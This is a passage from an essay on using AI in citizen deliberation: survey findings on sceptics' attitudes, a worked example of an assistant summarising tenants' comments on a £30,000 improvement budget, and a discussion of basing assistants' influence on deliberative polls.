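The average combines different reactions. People who saw large benefits and few risks in AI lost little or no interest when it was involved, while those who were worried about it were clearly less interested. They also disliked AI most for the jobs its supporters think it does best, such as summarising and organising arguments, but didn't mind it checking facts. If worried people stay away, the participants no longer represent the public. That would be especially awkward for California's third round, which asked people about AI and, as Government Technology reports, used AI to process their answers.

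These findings seem to contradict those of Tessler and colleagues, whose participants knew that an algorithm had written the statements and still preferred them. But those participants had already agreed to take part and could judge the results, whereas the Germans were reacting to a description. Trying the process may win people over, but only if they agree to take part. Attitudes may also have changed since early 2025, as many more people now use AI. Organisers can keep sceptics involved by letting them take part on paper or in person, and by having people check the summaries. They shouldn't hide their use of AI, because anyone who found out later would have good reason to distrust the result.

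### Forty tenants and an ordinary assistant

The tenants' secretary can use the best parts of these designs without a special platform. Suppose the landlord has offered £30,000 for improvements. Of the forty comments, 28 ask for a play area, nine want the lift replaced and three would rather have lower rent. An assistant that only summarised the comments would probably report that most members want a play area, which is true but doesn't help the people on the top floor who can't manage the stairs.

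A better reply would be, "Most of the comments are requests for a play area, but seven of the nine people who want a new lift live on the top two floors, and two of them say they can't go out when the current one breaks. I've drafted two proposals. One is to spend everything on the play area. The other is to repair the lift and use what's left for a smaller play area, if the quotes allow it. I'd send both to all forty members and ask what's wrong with them. I can then revise the drafts. Neither would lower the rent, which three people want, so I've listed that separately."

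The separate count for the top floors uses the same idea as Polis, and the request for criticism comes from the Habermas Machine. The assistant can guess which draft each member would prefer, but it should tell the secretary that its guesses are not votes. It also has less training for this task than a system built for it. In 2024 Tessler and colleagues found some evidence that their small, specially trained model did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger general model, although today's assistants are far more capable than either.

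The secretary is a tenant herself, and the assistant sees only the comments she pastes in. It should ask her whether these are all the comments and whether her own is among them. It should also suggest that she circulate the originals with the summary, if their writers agree, because a member whose complaint about the lift was left out will notice sooner than the assistant could.

Deliberative polls could also guide how assistants talk to one person. Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* proposes that an assistant's influence on a user's views should resemble the effect of taking part in a deliberative poll on the same subject. Like Stray's account of neutrality, this standard allows for people changing their minds for good reasons. But it works only for subjects that have been polled this way, and the bus line has not. Polls in different countries may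 also move people in different directions. And an assistant that aimed for a known result would be steering its users.

Copying how the polls inform people is safer. Their organisers ask advisers with opposing views whether the briefing material is accurate and balanced, but don't ask them to agree with it. A county could have both bus-line campaigns check a page of facts in the same way, and assistants could then use that page to answer residents' questions.
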